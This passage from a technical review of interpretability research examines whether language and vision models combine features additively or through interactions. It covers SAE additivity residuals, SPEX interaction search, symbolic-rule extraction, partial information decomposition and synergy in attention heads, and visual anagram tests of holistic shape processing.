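5. Repeat the fit with a term for every pair of features, which brings the number of coefficients to 137.

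They use the term *SAE additivity residual* for the share of variance that the additive formula leaves unexplained. They measured it in three main models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) for six behaviours: copying a name, matching a verb to its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling facts, identifying a sentence's indirect object, and judging which of two quantities is greater.

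When the researchers replaced the later layers with a linear function, the residual was zero, so the method doesn't create interactions that are not there. With 1,000 prompts for each of the 18 combinations, the median residual ranged from 1.5% (Mistral on indirect objects) to 8.2% (Llama on pronouns), so an additive formula accounts for more than 90% of the variance in every combination. But the mixed function has a residual of 9%, so residuals of this size are compatible with interactions that supply nearly half the output in some cases.

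Ma and colleagues tested whether this near-additivity depends on using SAE features as the parts. They replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random blends of them, which cover the same space of activations and add up to the same total. The SAE features had a lower median residual in all 18 combinations. For Mistral, the gap was large on verbs (2.2% against 12.0%) but tiny on comparing quantities (6.5% against 6.6%). SAEs aren't trained to have additive effects on behaviour, so this is good evidence that their directions are better parts than arbitrary ones. But random blends are a weak baseline, and some other set of parts might have lower residuals than the SAE features.

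Adding terms for pairs improved the predictions in every case. Average *rank fidelity*, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the test subsets by score, rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula did worse with 120 randomly chosen triple terms in place of the 120 pair terms, so the gain did not come merely from having more coefficients.

Despite a rank fidelity of 0.9782, the additive formula made mistakes that would matter to someone using it. For Mistral on verbs, it was wrong for 12% of subsets about whether removing the other features would raise or lower the score. Including interactions between pairs of features cut this to 4.8%. Pairs accounted for about 83% of what the additive formula missed in Mistral's recall of facts, but only 28% in Gemma's comparisons of quantities, where the rest lies in interactions of three or more features.

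Additivity failed much more badly when the researchers added features to a model than when they removed them. They took 16 directions, each at a different layer, that another group had published for steering Llama-3.1 8B towards better answers, and tested 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Test | Measure | Additive formula | With pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing active features (average of 18 combinations) | Rank fidelity | 0.9782 | 0.9959 |
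| Adding steering directions | Rank fidelity | 0.5874 | 0.7790 |
| Adding steering directions | Variance missed | 64% | 39% |

The effects of single directions are therefore a poor guide to their combined effect, and accounting for pairs corrects only part of the error. The experiment does not show why. A push at one layer changes the activations that pushes at later layers add to, which could create real interactions in the network. Some of the interaction may also come from scoring answers as either right or wrong, because two pushes that are each too weak to change an answer may change it together. Accounting for pairs raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 for law, and lowered it slightly for three more of the 14 subjects. With only 100 questions on each subject, the formula may have fitted peculiarities of the combinations used to build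 it.

### What a low residual leaves out

The removal experiments keep everything outside the 16 features fixed, so they can't detect interactions between those features and the rest of the network. If a seventeenth feature were always on and doubled the effect of the third, the experiment would record a large separate effect for the third feature and no interaction. Larger sets of features showed more interaction. In Gemma-3 1B, the residual for comparing quantities rose from 4.6% with six features to 8.7% with 20. In a smaller version of the steering test, it rose from 26% to 79%. A circuit with hundreds of features could depend on interactions much more than these sets do, but the trend between six and 20 features isn't enough to estimate how much.

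The design also misses any integration done by earlier layers. For the XOR network, an additive formula explains none of the variance if we take the two inputs as the parts, but all of it if we take the hidden units, because the network's interactions have all happened before that point of measurement.

Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, where the residual fell from early to late layers in eight of nine cases. For Mistral's name-copying, it was 17.7% at layer 8 and 2.0% at layer 24. In the tiny model Pythia-70M, it fell from 13.7% to 0.07%. The residual also fell in eight of the nine cases for random blends of features, so part of the trend has nothing to do with SAEs. After a late measurement, fewer layers remain to combine anything. The low figures in the main comparison come from layers well into each model, so they describe what the remaining layers do with features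 that earlier layers may have built from many words.

Each intervention alters only one token's activations, so the experiment does not measure how features of different words combine. The size of the intervention also matters. When the researchers removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine cases, which fits Wimsatt's warning that almost anything looks additive over a short enough range. The exact residuals are less reliable than the comparisons between formulas, because drawing a fresh sample of subsets typically changed a prompt's residual by about 14% but changed the rank fidelity by less than half a per cent.

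### Interactions among words

Starting from the words of the prompt avoids the problem that earlier layers may already have combined the features. But a prompt of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, too many to test one by one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the important interactions without listing all the candidates. It relies on *sparsity*, the assumption that only a few interactions are large.

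Kang and colleagues mask different selections of words and record the model's output each time. In the averaged form of a function, such as 3.5 ± 2 ± 2.5 ± 1, every interaction contributes a fixed amount whose sign depends on whether an even or an odd number of its words are masked. Each interaction therefore has its own pattern of pluses and minuses across a series of masks, like a codeword in a digital transmission. They choose the masks so that a standard algorithm for correcting transmission errors can work out from the outputs which words belong to a large interaction. They then subtract the interactions they have found and search for more.

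The SPEX paper gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the model's classification from positive to negative. Methods that score one word at a time assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", but SPEX finds the double negative. On long inputs, its formulas predicted the outputs for randomly masked text up to about 20% better than those methods. In one question-answering test with 128 sentences, the largest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

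Interactions can also be negative. When a model described a picture of a dog playing with a basketball, different parts of the dog had negative interactions, because any one of them was nearly enough to show that there was a dog. The patches showing the dog and those showing the ball had a positive interaction, so they contributed more together than the sum of their separate contributions.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to diagnose an error. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. A method that scores words individually attributed the error to the word "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Together these words recall the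 original puzzle, and the researchers suggest that the model had overfitted to it. This is a useful hypothesis about the cause that would not have come from a list of single words, but it does not identify which parts of the model combine the four words.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a 100-word prompt. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by using a second regularity. Removing one member from a large interaction usually leaves a set that is also a large interaction. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, more than 80% of the sets formed this way from the largest interactions were themselves among the largest. ProxySPEX therefore fits a model made of decision trees, which tend to build complex rules out of simpler ones, to the outputs for masked prompts, and reads the interactions off the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match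 the accuracy of the full set, for inputs of up to 512 words.

Part of this hierarchy follows from the arithmetic. In the averaged form, the term 4ab becomes 1 ± 1 ± 1 ± 1, so an interaction between two inputs brings separate effects of equal size with it. Any rule of the form "if all these words are present, add so much" likewise brings an effect of equal size for every smaller set of its words. XOR, by contrast, has no separate effects in its averaged form. The finding thus suggests that the interactions in these models are mostly of the "all present" kind and seldom resemble XOR. That would help explanation, because people find such rules easier to follow. But the decision trees do worse on functions without this hierarchy, as Butler and colleagues confirmed with artificial examples, so the method would probably miss XOR-like interactions if a model had them.

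Butler and colleagues also treated attention heads as the parts. They switched off random selections of the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variance in deeper layers. Ma and colleagues found the opposite for SAE features. The two experiments used different parts and different behaviours, and one switched off whole heads while the other subtracted directions at a single token. Neither trend is a general law about depth. Butler and colleagues also found that choosing which heads to keep by taking interactions into account gave a more accurate model than choosing them by their separate effects.

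### Interactions as logical rules

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, make a bolder claim about sparsity in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They argue that the way a network handles an input amounts to a short list of logical rules. An AND rule adds a fixed amount to the output if all its words are present, and an OR rule does if at least one is. The researchers choose about ten words or phrases in a prompt, run the network on all 1,024 ways of masking them, and find the rules that reproduce every output to within a small tolerance while keeping the total size of the effects as small as possible.

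Some set of rules always achieves this, since any function of on/off inputs is a sum of such terms, but few of the rules mattered in the models tested. Out of 2,048 possible rules, the average number with a noticeable effect ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across these models, which included image classifiers, a classifier of three-dimensional shapes and language models of up to 14 billion parameters. The 100 largest rules accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the outputs. The number with a noticeable effect did not grow with model size.

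Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this sparsity. They assume that a network's average output rises steadily as more words are unmasked, and that it does so smoothly. Most networks they tested meet both conditions on most inputs. The mixed function meets the first, since its average output is 0 with no inputs on, 2.5 with one and 9 with two. XOR fails it, with averages of 0, 1 and 0. Under these conditions, they derive an upper limit on the number of noticeable rules. The limit also depends on how far positive and negative rules cancel out, which they measured in real networks and did not derive. The theorem therefore explains sparsity only if cancellation is limited, and they found that it usually was.

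The rules carry over to some extent from one input to another. For a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, a list of the 100 most common rules covered 83% of the noticeable rules for an average photograph. For motorbikes in the shape classifier, the figure was 69%. Rules with few inputs also generalised better. Two image networks of the same design, trained on separate halves of a dataset, shared more than 70% of the effect of rules with one input, but only about a third of the effect of rules with six. During training, rules with many inputs weakened at first and then grew stronger as the network began to overfit. At least in that network, then, much of the complex interaction was a by-product of memorising examples, and a researcher interested in the network's general skills could reasonably leave it out.

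The evidence does not establish that these rules are the network's own logic. Ten chosen phrases are a small part of most prompts, and the researchers left all the other words unmasked, which hides interactions with those words just as Ma and colleagues' method hides interactions with features outside their 16. A hundred rules are far fewer than 1,024 outputs, but they are still a long explanation of how a network treats ten phrases in one sentence. The rules are also derived entirely from outputs, so, like the formula a + b − 2ab for the XOR network, they can match every output without describing how the network computes it. Zhang and colleagues accept this in part, writing that other representations are possible and that their rules are not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. They nevertheless suggest that the rules may be more fundamental than neurons because different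 models share them. But two models that have learned the same language could respond alike to the same phrases with different internal workings.

### "Star", "coffee" and Starbucks

The experiments so far measure how features or words combine in their effects on behaviour, but features might also combine within the activations. An ordinary SAE represents every activation pattern as a sum of feature directions. To represent a text about Starbucks, it can either use a separate direction for the company or add its directions for stars and coffee, which wouldn't distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention both. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds terms for pairs and triples of features to the decoder. When "star" and "coffee" are both active, the decoder also adds a direction for the pair, scaled by the product of their strengths.

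Giving a pair of features its own direction formalises Smolensky's example of a cup of coffee, in which some units represented the cup and the coffee together and neither alone. A table of directions for every pair of 16,384 features would be enormous, so PolySAE builds all the pair directions from a small shared set, usually of 64. This adds about 3% to the number of parameters for the small language model GPT-2. If a few shared directions can cover most pairs, the changes from context to context are regular, and a rule can replace the list of pair directions.

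The learned pair terms capture more than which features often occur together. Their strength barely correlated with how often the two features were active at the same token (0.06), whereas the corresponding correlation for an ordinary SAE was 0.82. Koromilas and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to rate 70,000 of the stronger pairs by how well the text matched the combined concept, and 12% scored above 0.9. One pair combines "genetic" and "mod" to give "genetically modified", and another combines "secret" and "WikiLeaks" to give the title "WikiSecrets". The individual features also became easier to use. A simple classifier using only one feature was more accurate at identifying a text's topic or language, by about eight points out of 100 on average.

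Two results count against reading this as proof that networks store such combinations as products. First, adding pair terms did not make the reconstruction more accurate overall, as it should have if the activations contained a good deal of pair structure that sums cannot express. Across 12 comparisons on four models, the error was lower with the new terms in three, the same in two and higher in seven. Second, an ordinary SAE of the same size describes the activations about as well. The pair terms change how that description is divided among the features.

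The steering experiment doesn't test the pair terms either. Koromilas and colleagues tried to push GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts by adding the separate directions for two features, leaving out the direction for the pair. PolySAE's directions beat an ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27. For example, with the features for Canada and oil and a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, PolySAE's directions led the model to name Keystone XL, while the ordinary SAE's directions led to a different pipeline. The result therefore shows that training with pair terms produces better separate directions, which then work by plain addition.

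### Claflin's separate space for integration

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, the independent researcher Omar Claflin (2026) proposes that networks encode two kinds of information in the same activations. Feature identity is which concepts are present, and feature integration is how they combine, as when "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis". On this view, SAEs find only feature identity, and what they fail to reconstruct is largely feature integration. If this were right, it would support the critics, because the standard tool would routinely discard integration.

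Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on the middle layer of a three-billion-parameter model, then used a second network to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from its features. The network's linear part adds up weighted features, and its nonlinear part multiplies features together. The network reduced the error by 23.4%. The linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction and the nonlinear part 4.5%.

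An SAE's decoder already computes a weighted sum of features, so the 95.5% shows that the original SAE could have been better, not that the network stores combinations separately. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might have learned these linear patterns. Only the remaining 4.5% could be integration in the sense of an interaction between features.

Claflin then trained the SAE and the additional parts together, which reduced the error by 41.3% compared with an SAE alone. He also put the reconstructed activations back into the model and measured the distortion of its predictions. The linear part alone reduced the distortion by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. He emphasises that the nonlinear part achieves about a sixth of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters, but it adds only one percentage point to the linear part's reduction. Claflin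 acknowledges this overlap and says it may mean that most of the computation is of low order.

The joint training also produced two groups of features, one with small weights and one with larger weights. Claflin takes this as a sign that features specialise in integration or identity, but the specialisation is slight. The added parts carried 82.8% of the contribution of the features with small weights, measured by weight, and 71.3% of the contribution of the others.

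His most direct evidence is an experiment on formality and emotion. He trained another SAE on the nonlinear part, which gave 7,500 "integration features", and ranked them by how much their activity varied across texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. He then set the most sensitive feature, number 4022, to different strengths and measured how the model's preference changed for four groups of words, such as formal, unemotional words ("therefore") and casual, emotional ones ("totally"). One group's change went against the pattern of the other three, and a test for an interaction between formality and emotion gave p = 0.027.

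A result at least that strong would turn up by chance about once in 37 tries if there were no interaction. The result concerns one feature, which he selected from thousands in one layer of one model, and he does not report repeating the test on fresh texts. He chose the feature by its activity, not by its effect on the words, so the selection does not guarantee a positive result. He also checked another feature that was not sensitive to the texts, and it had no such effect. These precautions make the finding worth following up, but one borderline result is still not evidence for a second kind of encoding.

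The test also changes only one feature and compares the effects on four groups of words, so it does not measure an interaction between two features. Measuring an interaction in the inclusion-exclusion sense would require turning a formality feature and an emotion feature on separately and together, and comparing the outputs. Even a strong result from that experiment would fit the simpler view that the later layers respond non-additively to ordinary features, which Ma and colleagues found in all the models they tested without assuming a separate space. Claflin also could not say what feature 4022 represents. When he looked for the texts that most strongly activated his integration features, he found mostly words such as "that" and closing brackets.

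## Information that the parts carry only together

The experiments on interactions measured effects on a network's output. Other researchers, many of them from neuroscience and complex systems research, ask how much an observer could learn about an outcome from each part of a system, and how much only from several parts together. They call the second amount *synergy*. Some of them treat it as an exact measure of how far a whole exceeds its parts. Critics doubt that holistic features can be defined this exactly.

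### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has none. The information that one thing gives about another is the average amount by which learning the first reduces uncertainty about the second.

Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced *partial information decomposition* in 2010. It divides the information that two sources give about a target into four amounts. Information is redundant if either source alone gives it, unique to a source if only that source gives it, and synergistic if only the two together give it. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two letters. If both contain the same plain message, the information is redundant. If one contains an encrypted message and the other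 contains the key, the information is synergistic, because neither letter alone tells the reader anything about the message.

The amounts obey three equations:

- information from *a* alone = redundant + unique to *a*
- information from *b* alone = redundant + unique to *b*
- information from both = redundant + unique to *a* + unique to *b* + synergistic

When the inputs to XOR, *a* and *b*, are independent fair coin tosses, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing only *a* leaves those odds unchanged, because the output equals *b* if *a* is 0 and the opposite of *b* if *a* is 1. So *a* alone gives 0 bits of information about the output, and so does *b*. Together they determine the output and give 1 bit. If no amount can be negative, the first two equations make the redundant and unique amounts zero, and the third leaves 1 bit of synergy.

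XOR is unusually simple, because three equations normally can't determine four unknowns. An AND gate outputs 1 in one case out of four, so its output has 0.811 bits of uncertainty. If *a* is 0, the output is 0, and if *a* is 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Half a bit of uncertainty remains on average, so *a* gives 0.311 bits of information about the output, as does *b*. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives synergy = 0.189 + redundancy. The redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, so the synergy could be anything from 0.189 to 0.5 bits. To get a single figure, researchers have to add a rule for measuring redundancy.

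| Function of two fair on/off inputs | Bits from *a* alone | Bits from both | Synergy in bits, depending on the rule | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.189 to 0.5 | 1 |
| Additive: 2a + 3b | 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Mixed: 2a + 3b + 4ab | 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 4 |

### Why synergy is not interaction

The additive and mixed functions each give a different output for every combination of inputs, and information measures depend only on which outcomes an observer can tell apart, not on how large they are. Liardi and colleagues say that statistical measures generally should not change when outcomes are relabelled. Any rule for redundancy that meets this condition therefore assigns the two functions the same synergy, although the mixed function has an interaction of 4 and the additive function has none.

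Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, describe a plain sum as synergistic. In their example, the first step of a problem gives 3x, the second gives 2y, and the answer is 3x + 2y. The two steps determine the answer only together. But x and y do not interact, because raising x by one raises the answer by 3 whatever y is.

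Inputs can also interact without synergy. Suppose that *b* is always a copy of *a*. XOR then always outputs 0, so the inputs carry no information about the output and the synergy is zero. The interaction is still −2, and an experimenter could find it by changing *a* without changing *b*. Synergy depends on which inputs a function receives, whereas the interaction depends on how the function responds to changes in them.

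Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, make a related distinction between how a system works and the statistical patterns it produces. Their example has three tiny magnets, or spins, each pointing up or down, with every pair coupled so that the two tend to point in opposite directions. Because there are only two directions, at least one pair always matches. If the coupling is so strong that all three never point the same way, six of the eight arrangements remain, and they are equally likely. Separately the spins have 3 bits of uncertainty, but jointly only 2.585, so they share 0.415 bits. Any two of them share only 0.082 bits, and the three pairs add up to 0.245. The couplings between pairs therefore produce a dependence that the pairs, examined one at a time, do not account for. A pattern involving three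 parts does not prove that the system contains a three-way interaction.

### The synergistic core of language models

In 2022, Andrea Luppi and colleagues reported that synergy in the human brain is concentrated in regions associated with complex thought, while redundancy dominates in regions that handle the senses and movement. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for the same organisation in language models. They proceeded as follows:

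1. Give a model prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another, and let it write 100 tokens in reply to each.
2. At every token, record a single number for each attention head, the overall size of its output (the square root of the sum of the squares).
3. For every pair of heads, estimate how well their two numbers at one token predict their two numbers at the next. Count as synergy the predictive information that only the pair carries and that, at the next token, still only the pair carries. Count as redundancy the information that both heads carry and continue to carry.
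4. Average each head's results over all its partners, rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they used as parts the model's experts, sub-networks among which it chooses for each token. They connect the pattern with earlier findings that the first layers assemble tokens into words, the middle layers do more abstract work, and the last layers prepare the next token. Their measurements fit that account but do not test it.

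They tested whether the pattern comes from training by comparing copies of Pythia-1B that its developers had saved at many points during training. In the earliest copies, the ranks showed no orderly relation to depth, and the peak in the middle layers emerged gradually in later ones. The architecture was the same throughout, so the model must have learned this organisation.

Two ablation experiments then tested whether the synergistic heads matter. In the first, the researchers switched off more and more heads and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved from the original ones. The predictions moved further when they started with the most synergistic heads than when they switched off heads in random order. In the second, they added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the model on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most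 when the noise was in the most synergistic heads, less when it was in random heads, and least when it was in redundant ones. This is what one would expect from the definitions, because information that two heads both carry survives the loss of one of them, while information that only the pair carries does not.

Depth may explain part of the difference, though. Most synergistic heads are in the middle of the model and most redundant heads are near its ends, so the experiments compare damage to the middle with damage elsewhere. Separating synergy from position would require comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layers.

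Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only half of its heads: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. They ran each version five times. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the best accuracy on MATH, beating the random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and the redundant half by about 5. These figures compare the gap with the variation between runs, so they show a consistent gain but not necessarily a large one. With supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, the three versions did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that imitation encourages memorising, which any part of a network can do. But the two kinds of training also used different problem sets, which could have contributed to the difference.

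Their account also has to explain why other researchers have removed middle layers from language models without much loss. They reply that the tests in those studies may not have required much integration. If so, removing the same layers should do far more harm on tasks that require it, which an experiment could test.

The synergy is limited in what it can mean because each head is recorded as a single number, which leaves out the direction of its output. A head that writes "French" into the residual stream and one that writes "dog" with equal strength produce the same number. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification and that they did not analyse the ordinary layers between the attention layers. The synergy they measure is also information about how strongly two heads will respond at the next token, not about the model's answer, whereas in XOR it is information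 about the result of the computation.

The choice of target matters. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) studied 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They used the image and the text as sources and the model's answer as the target, and estimated what each source gives alone by replacing the other with random noise. On two of four benchmarks, models with more synergy were more accurate (correlations of about 0.75) and lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image. On the other two, which depended more on knowledge the models had learned from text, the relation was weaker. In the models whose layers they could analyse, synergy typically appeared in the middle-to-late layers and then jumped at the last layer, where the synergistic-core study found mostly redundancy. Both results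 can hold because they concern different sources and targets, but together they mean that synergy has no single location in a network.

### Emergence claims and reasoning steps

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a general use for these measures. AI researchers often call a system's behaviour emergent without saying what would show that it isn't. Riedl and Rosas suggest that a system should count as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter to its task. They apply the test to attention heads, groups of AI agents and people working with AI. They also grade evidence by whether researchers have detected synergy, located it, shown that it has effects, controlled it or used it to make predictions. By that standard, they place the work on the synergistic core as high as control,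 because training the synergistic heads improved the model. (Rosas is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent assessment.)

In one example, ten AI agents each chose a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The groups showed more synergy than chance would produce, but neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups did well. Groups did better when they had both, meaning the agents played different roles while aiming at the same goal.

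This definition of emergence is very easy to satisfy. Riedl and Rosas's examples mostly use a rule that sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources give alone. This is the largest redundancy the equations allow, so it also gives the largest synergy. For 2a + 3b, the rule gives 1 bit of synergy, so the total weight of a 2-kilogram stone and a 3-kilogram stone, each either present or absent, would count as emergent. Wimsatt's conditions classify the same total as a mere aggregate. A critic who uses "holistic" to mean that effects are not additive needs a stricter test.

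Halder and colleagues use the decomposition to test whether each step in the reasoning a model writes before answering gives new information about the answer or repeats what earlier steps gave. They use another model to generate up to 50 versions of a problem and its solution with different numbers. They convert each step to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sort these lists into ten clusters, and use the cluster frequencies to estimate the redundant, unique and synergistic information. They label a step repetitive if the redundant part sufficiently outweighs both the step's unique part and the synergy. On steps that people had already marked as redundant or not, these labels were right 61.9% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than labels based on comparing the steps' wording or measuring the information they add.

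The improvement is useful, but the success rate is still modest and the estimates behind it are fragile. Three variables with ten clusters each have 1,000 possible combinations, far too many to estimate reliably from 50 examples. Even with 1,000 examples, the estimated synergy for one step rose from 0.12 to 0.34 when the researchers used 20 clusters instead of ten. They also report that solutions with more repetitive steps tend to be longer, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.95. The correlation is partly a result of how they count, because a longer solution usually has more steps that could be repetitive.

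### Pairs, rules and mechanisms

Both the core study and most of the other examples measure synergy only between two sources. Suppose that an output is 1 when an odd number of three fair inputs are on. No single input or pair gives any information about the output, but all three together give 1 bit, so a study of pairs would find no synergy. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) reports a similar result for systems whose members interact in groups, where synergy appeared only at the level of the group and lower-order measures missed it. Riedl and Rosas accept that the core study misses synergy of this kind. The obstacle is partly computational, because a language model has hundreds or thousands of heads and the number of amounts of information to calculate rises steeply with the number of sources, from four for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four,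 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to measuring redundancy and report no consensus on which is best. Researchers have proposed many properties that a good measure should have, but some contradict each other, so no measure can have them all.

Let the target be an exact copy of two independent fair inputs, so that it is 00, 01, 10 or 11. Each input gives 1 bit about it, and the two together give 2. Williams and Beer's original measure assigns 1 bit of redundancy to these inputs, although they have nothing in common, and the equations then require 1 bit of synergy too. Many researchers find this absurd and prefer measures that assign zero to both. The rule in Riedl and Rosas's examples also gives 1 bit of each. If two attention heads never affect each other and each simply repeats its last value, their next values are a copy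 of their present ones, so this rule assigns synergy to the pair even though nothing is integrated. The core study used a rule of this family, and some of the synergy it found may have the same origin. Comparing its results with artificial data in which each head follows only its own past would help to show how much. Riedl used a similar check for his groups of agents.

For an AND gate, Riedl and Rosas also calculate synergy in another way, as the most that anyone could reveal about the output without revealing anything about either input alone. The best choice is to reveal only whether the inputs match. If they differ, the output must be 0, and if they match, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This gives 0.311 bits, compared with 0.5 under the other rule. Both figures are correct because the two rules measure different things, but a reader of a claim about synergy needs to know which rule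 the researchers used.

Even when the amount of synergy is undisputed, it doesn't determine how a system combines its parts. The three-unit network that computes XOR and a table that lists its four answers both have exactly 1 bit of synergy between their inputs. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026), a review, concludes that observing synergy doesn't identify a mechanism unless researchers also intervene, observe the dynamics in enough detail or make further assumptions. Observing synergy can still rule some mechanisms out. For instance, parts can't produce synergy if they don't interact and only respond in the same way over time to one shared source of Gaussian noise. Riedl and Rosas likewise advise researchers to treat the four amounts as descriptions of behaviour. For claims about mechanism, they recommend ablation, or fitting models with interactions of increasing order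 and comparing how well they fit. Ma and colleagues made a similar model comparison with SAE features.

### The same pieces, a different animal

Vision offers a clearer case of a property that belongs to an arrangement. People recognise Polanyi's familiar face partly from how its features are arranged. Researchers have long suspected that image classifiers can work without using arrangement. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced BagNets, networks that classify a photograph from patches at most 33 pixels wide, without regard to where the patches are. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the three versions classified between 41% and 61% of images correctly. A network can therefore do well on ordinary photographs without combining distant parts, so its accuracy on them does not show whether it combines those parts.

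Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, built a test that such a strategy cannot pass. An *object anagram* is a pair of images made of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, say, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. They made each pair with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, the generator computed changes that would make the image more like a wolf, and changes that would make the rearranged image more like an elephant. The program then moved the elephant changes back to the pieces' original positions and applied both sets.

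The *Configural Shape Score* is the share of pairs in which a network identifies both animals correctly. With nine categories, guessing succeeds in one of 81 pairs, or 1.2% of the time. A network that only adds up evidence from the pieces, ignoring their positions, gives the same answer for both images and so gets at most one right. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. These low scores also count against the possibility that networks recognise the animals from small details where two pieces meet, since the BagNets had access to such details.

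Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks on the anagrams. Scores ranged from almost zero to nearly the level of people who saw each image for three-quarters of a second. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of these scores. Two networks of similar design, both known as ViT-B/16, scored 76.4% and 75.0% on ImageNet, but 23.6% and 77.8% on the anagrams. The first had learned from labelled categories, and the second, a SigLIP model, from images paired with text. The highest scores came from transformers trained either on image–text pairs or on images without labels. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers got SigLIP's answers by matching images with category names, and most other networks' answers through a classifier trained on ImageNet.

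Earlier research had measured sensitivity to shape by showing networks images with conflicting clues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Networks that answer "cat" have a shape bias, and those that answer "elephant" have a texture bias. Across the 86 networks, shape bias and the Configural Shape Score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Three training methods that raise shape bias raised the Configural Shape Score little or not at all. Doshi and colleagues explain that shape bias is relative, so a network can increase it by using texture less without becoming any better at shape. To show this, they removed the conflicting texture from the background only, and shape bias rose considerably although the networks had not changed. The Configural Shape Score also predicted several other abilities better than shape bias did. Its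 correlation with resistance to image noise, for example, was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias.

### Tracing the ability to the middle layers

To find out how networks solve the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2-B/14, a transformer trained on unlabelled images that scored 61.1%. It divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, and only attention can move information between them. In one block of layers at a time, the researchers let each patch attend either only to neighbours within one or two steps or only to patches further away. The token used to produce the final answer could always attend to everything.

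The score fell sharply when patches in the middle blocks could attend only to their neighbours, and much less when the same restriction applied to the early or late blocks. It hardly changed when patches could attend only to distant patches. In the ViT-B/16 that scored 23.6%, blocking distant attention lowered the score less. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the ability depends on long-range interactions in the intermediate layers.

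This is plausible because each piece is 64 pixels wide, about four and a half of the network's patches, so a patch that attends at most two steps away attends mostly to its own piece. But the two conditions also differ in how much of the image they block. A patch has at most 13 patches within two steps, including itself, and at least 243 beyond, so the first condition blocks about 95% of the image and the second about 5%. A third condition, in which each patch attends to 13 distant patches, would show how much the result depends on distance and how much on the amount blocked.

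A separate experiment, which also works for networks without attention, supports the conclusion. The researchers compared how similarly a network represents images that share pieces but show different animals, and images that show the same animal in different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, which scored 77.8%, images that shared pieces had the more similar representations. Shortly after the midpoint, representations of the same animal began to resemble each other, and by the last layer sharing pieces made no difference. ResNet50, which scored 16.7%, showed no such change. Across all the networks, those with higher scores tended to have final representations that depended more on the animal (a correlation of 0.80) and less on the pieces (−0.70).

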